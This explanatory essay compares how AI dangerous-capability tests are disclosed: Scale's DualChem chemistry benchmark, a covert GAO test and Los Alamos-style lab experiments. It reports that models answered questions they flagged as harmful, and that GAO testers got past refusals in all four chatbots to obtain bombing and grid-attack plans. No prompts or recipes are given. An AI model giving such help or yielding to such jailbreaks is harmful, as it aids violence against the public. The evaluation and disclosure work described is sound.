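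Scale has published overall results for about 30 frontier models but withheld the data so that models cannot be trained on it. According to FedScoop, the models typically answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best got about 67% right. The models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a question as having possible harmful uses, it usually answered. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

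The last finding is useful to developers because it shows that their models do not connect a warning sign with a decision to refuse. The scores are harder to interpret. FedScoop gives no result for human chemists, so it is unclear whether 67% is alarming. Scale describes DualChem as a way to study how much a model can help a novice, but the scores measure the models' own answers, and no novice is reported to have taken part. Outsiders have to rely on Scale, which sells testing services to governments and companies, for assurance that the questions are good. Livermore has the people best placed to check the questions, but FedScoop's account does not mention a national laboratory.

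The other project came from GAO, the audit office of Congress. In the spring of 2026, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, its staff secretly tested whether Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok would help plan attacks. They used two of the models to plan a bombing and two to plan an attack on the economy. In November GAO reported that each model had produced a plan in less than 12 hours (FedScoop, *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*). Two suggested explosives in a vehicle, and two suggested a drone attack on the electricity grid. Outside experts confirmed that the explosives would work and that the grid attack would have an effect.

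GAO published its general findings and the four companies' replies, but withheld its prompts, the recipes and the name of the model that gave each answer. All four models refused requests, removed information or suspended the account at some point, but the testers got past the safeguards each time. One company pointed out that, of more than 300 prompts, a third had produced harmless answers, a third had been refused and the rest had been redirected towards something safer. GAO's Kevin Walsh replied that the testers had still obtained what they wanted.

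Anthropic raised the more serious objection that GAO had not measured what its testers could have found without a model, so it could not say how much uplift the models gave. The Los Alamos experiment had a comparison group, though a tiny one. Anthropic also objected that the models were hard to compare because they had faced different scenarios. GAO's test did not cover chemical or biological weapons, and its results may not carry over to them. Experts can judge whether a described explosive would detonate, but a biological plan depends much more on whether someone can carry it out.

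Printing the replies let readers weigh these objections. The companies could also respond to the test itself. OpenAI ran the requests on its newer GPT-6 Astra and reported that the model refused the prompts behind three earlier responses that OpenAI judged to have broken its rules. GAO could evidently discuss its prompts with the companies while keeping them from the public, so developers could fix the weaknesses without showing attackers how to exploit them.

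| | What is public | What is withheld | Who could repeat the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos experiment | Procedure, each participant's results, source of funding | Participants' backgrounds, who received expert help | Anyone with a suitable laboratory |
| DualChem | Number and subjects of questions, overall scores | The held-out questions | Scale and the government |
| GAO's covert test | Scenarios, outline of the plans, companies' replies | Prompts, recipes, which model gave which plan | GAO, and roughly anyone who writes new prompts |
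| Federal tests of American companies' models since 2024 | The total number of evaluations, including other models | Subjects, results and testers | Government testers |

A benchmark like DualChem is better for comparing successive models, because its questions stay the same, but GAO's approach would better suit a classified evaluation at a national laboratory. Livermore, for instance, could publish how many chemists took part, how they chose their questions, what they compared the model with and how the developer replied, while keeping the questions and answers secret. The comparison would be essential, because without it the developer could raise the same objection as Anthropic.

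The laboratories would find it harder to publish their results than GAO did. GAO answers to Congress, and it tested products already on sale, without telling the companies. Laboratory staff in a federal test take direction from the Department of Energy, and they may be testing an unreleased model that its developer can refuse to lend again. Before the test began, when neither side knew the result, the laboratories and the developer would have to agree on what to publish.
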